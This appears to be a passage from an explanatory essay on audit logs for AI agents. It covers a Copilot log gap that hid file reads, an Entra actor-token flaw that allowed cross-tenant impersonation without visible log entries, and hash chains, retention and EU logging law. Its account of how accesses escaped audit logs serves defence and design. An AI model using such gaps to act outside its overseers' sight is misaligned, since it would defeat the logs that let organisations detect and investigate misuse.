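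Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes missing information in the log entries for files stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. This suggests that the log still recorded the conversation, but not the file. There would have been no ordinary file-access entry either, because when Copilot opens a file for a user, the log is designed to show a Copilot interaction instead. Korman considers that design correct, since the user didn't open the file directly. But with this design, one missing reference removed the only evidence of the access. If the document service had also logged each read, naming the user and Copilot separately, an investigator could have compared the two logs.

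Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It assigned no CVE number and told him three days before the fix that it had no plans to inform customers. It first explained that it issues CVEs when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman objects that companies use these logs to investigate incidents and meet legal requirements. His objection seems right. Although customers had nothing to install, they needed to know that someone may still have read a file through Copilot before the fix even if the log has no entry for it.

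Datadog Security Labs found a separate gap in Copilot Studio, where some administrative changes to agents produced no log entries even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. In both cases, someone found the gap only by performing an action and then looking for its log entry. A provider can run the same check with its synthetic firms by confirming after each test that every call, allowed or refused, left a record.

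### Cross-tenant impersonation in Entra ID

Ten days after Korman's discovery, Dirk-jan Mollema of Outsider Security reported a flaw in Microsoft's Entra sign-in service that combined excess authority with weak logging (*One Token to rule them all*, 2025). Microsoft's services used internal credentials called actor tokens to act for a user when contacting one another. An older interface to the company directory didn't properly check which tenant such a token came from. Someone with a token from their own tenant could therefore act as any user, including an administrator, in almost any other organisation that used Entra.

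Microsoft's systems did not log when they issued an actor token, and even if they had, the log entry would have appeared in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's. The part that named the user was unsigned, and a service could write it without contacting Entra, so that step left no entry either. The old interface didn't log reads. An attacker could therefore have copied a company's user list and security settings without leaving any trace the company could see.

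Changes usually did produce log entries, but these combined the user name of the impersonated administrator with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. To anyone who didn't know this pattern, the administrator appeared to have made the change. Mollema and two other researchers wrote a detection query that looks for users with a service's display name. The query has to exclude some operations, such as creating groups, because Microsoft's services legitimately perform them in the same way. A delegated token with separate, signed entries for the user and the service would have allowed both to be identified correctly in the log.

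Microsoft released a fix worldwide within three days and added further restrictions in August. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025) corrected its severity rating from 9.0 to 10.0 out of 10 because the original entry wrongly described the attack as complex. It lists the flaw as not exploited. Mollema reports that this finding rests on Microsoft's internal telemetry, so customers must trust Microsoft that nobody used the flaw to read their data.

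The advisory also notes that customers didn't need to take any action and that Microsoft issued the CVE for transparency. The explanation Microsoft first gave Korman therefore can't be its general rule. Its later explanation, that it issues such CVEs only for critical flaws, fits both cases. But a flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether to tell customers that their logs are incomplete.

### What a hash chain proves

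People who can edit a log can hide what they did. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short value, such that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same value. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the records in order, the log stores with each one

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where ‖ joins two texts and H₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the current record and, through the previous hash, on every record before it.

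Suppose the ledger's provider writes three records on Monday and sends H₃ to North that evening. On Wednesday, someone at the provider replaces Ana's name in r₂ with Ben's. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets a different H₂, and therefore a different H₃, which doesn't match North's copy. Deleting a record or reordering the records has the same effect.

The copy outside the provider's control is essential. Without it, the person who changed r₂ could recalculate every later hash and leave a consistent chain, or cut off the last few records and leave a shorter one. Even with the copy, changes made on Monday before the provider sent H₃ go undetected, so the provider should send the latest hash often.

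A hash chain can't reveal that an event was never recorded, because the hashes are computed only from existing records. If Microsoft had chained its Copilot log, the chain would have verified correctly throughout the months of missing entries. A hash chain also can't detect a record that was false when it was written. Carla's write-off would still appear under Ana's name, and verification would confirm only that nobody had altered the entry since.

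To find missing entries, an investigator needs a second source that the program that writes the log doesn't control. North can compare the agent's log with its own bank statement, and the provider can compare the tool server's log with the ledger's list of changes. If the ledger shows six write-offs and the tool server logged five, one entry is missing or someone bypassed the tool server. Missing reads are harder to find because reads don't change the ledger, so the ledger service has to log them itself.

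*Delegation Without Trust* makes a complete, tamper-evident audit log one of its eight requirements. None of the four frameworks it examines provides one by default. Five of the nine standards it compares help in part, but none is enough by itself. It rates MCP's authorization rules inconsistently, as absent in one comparison and partial in the other. All 11 direct attacks in the paper's tests targeted tokens and permissions, so the tests don't prove that its own broker's log meets the requirement.

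### Retention and other tenants' entries

A log that links each request to a person is sensitive. It reveals which debts Ana looked into and when Ben works, and if it stores the full conversation, it also contains a copy of the ledger data the agent returned. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft deliberately keeps conversation text out of its main audit log, which records only metadata, and investigators retrieve prompts through a separate tool. Microsoft explains that companies using Copilot Studio can set retention policies that prevent message text from being stored. They can also switch off the audit logs, which is much riskier.

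Metadata is enough for the tenant and rights queries. The approval query requires the arguments, or at least a hash of them, and tracing an injection requires the text the model read. A reasonable compromise is to keep the metadata for a long time and the text only briefly, with stricter access controls.

Microsoft keeps audit records for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned on paid logging. That period would have been long enough to cover Asana's five-week exposure, but not the year or so between Bargury's report and the Copilot fix.

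Deletion conflicts with a hash chain, because nobody can recompute a hash without the record. The provider can avoid this by chaining a hash of each record instead of the record itself:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ hash(rᵢ ‖ sᵢ)).

The provider can then delete the record rᵢ and the random value sᵢ, keeping only the inner hash, and the chain still verifies. If the inner hash did not include sᵢ, someone could work out the deleted record by hashing every likely combination of name, action and amount until one matched.

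A shared log also needs the same tenant boundary as the ledger. When Ben read South's invoices during North's task, the entry concerned both firms. Each should learn about its own side, but neither has a right to everything:

| Field | Shown to North | Shown to South |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Ben | Ben |
| Working tenant | North | Another client |
| Resource | Data outside North | South's unpaid invoices |
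| Result | Hidden | 4 rows |
| Recipients | Ben and North's readers | Ben and people outside South |

South needs this entry because the data belonged to it. The Entra flaw shows what happens when only the requester's side can receive the record. The provider can keep a separate hash chain for each firm, so that South can verify its entries without seeing North's. If South wants the figures deleted, it will need to know who has them, and the provider may have to reveal North's name. Both firms' contracts with the provider should specify when the provider may reveal a firm's name.

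### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and allow the system's provider and users to monitor how it works. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

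These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

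Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An agent that lists overdue invoices is probably not one of them, but an agent that decides which people can have credit probably is. Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 wouldn't require most of Ben's record. It prescribes particular contents, including the identity of the people who checked the results, only for remote biometric identification. Other high-risk systems could meet the general duty with a log that names the service account for every action. The six-month minimum is also slightly longer than 180 days, so a company relying on Microsoft's paid logs would have to export them before they expired.

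Some laws already require access records. In the United States, the HIPAA security rule requires healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Pistachio pointed out that, because of the Copilot gap, a hospital relying on Microsoft's log to comply could have had missing entries without knowing it.
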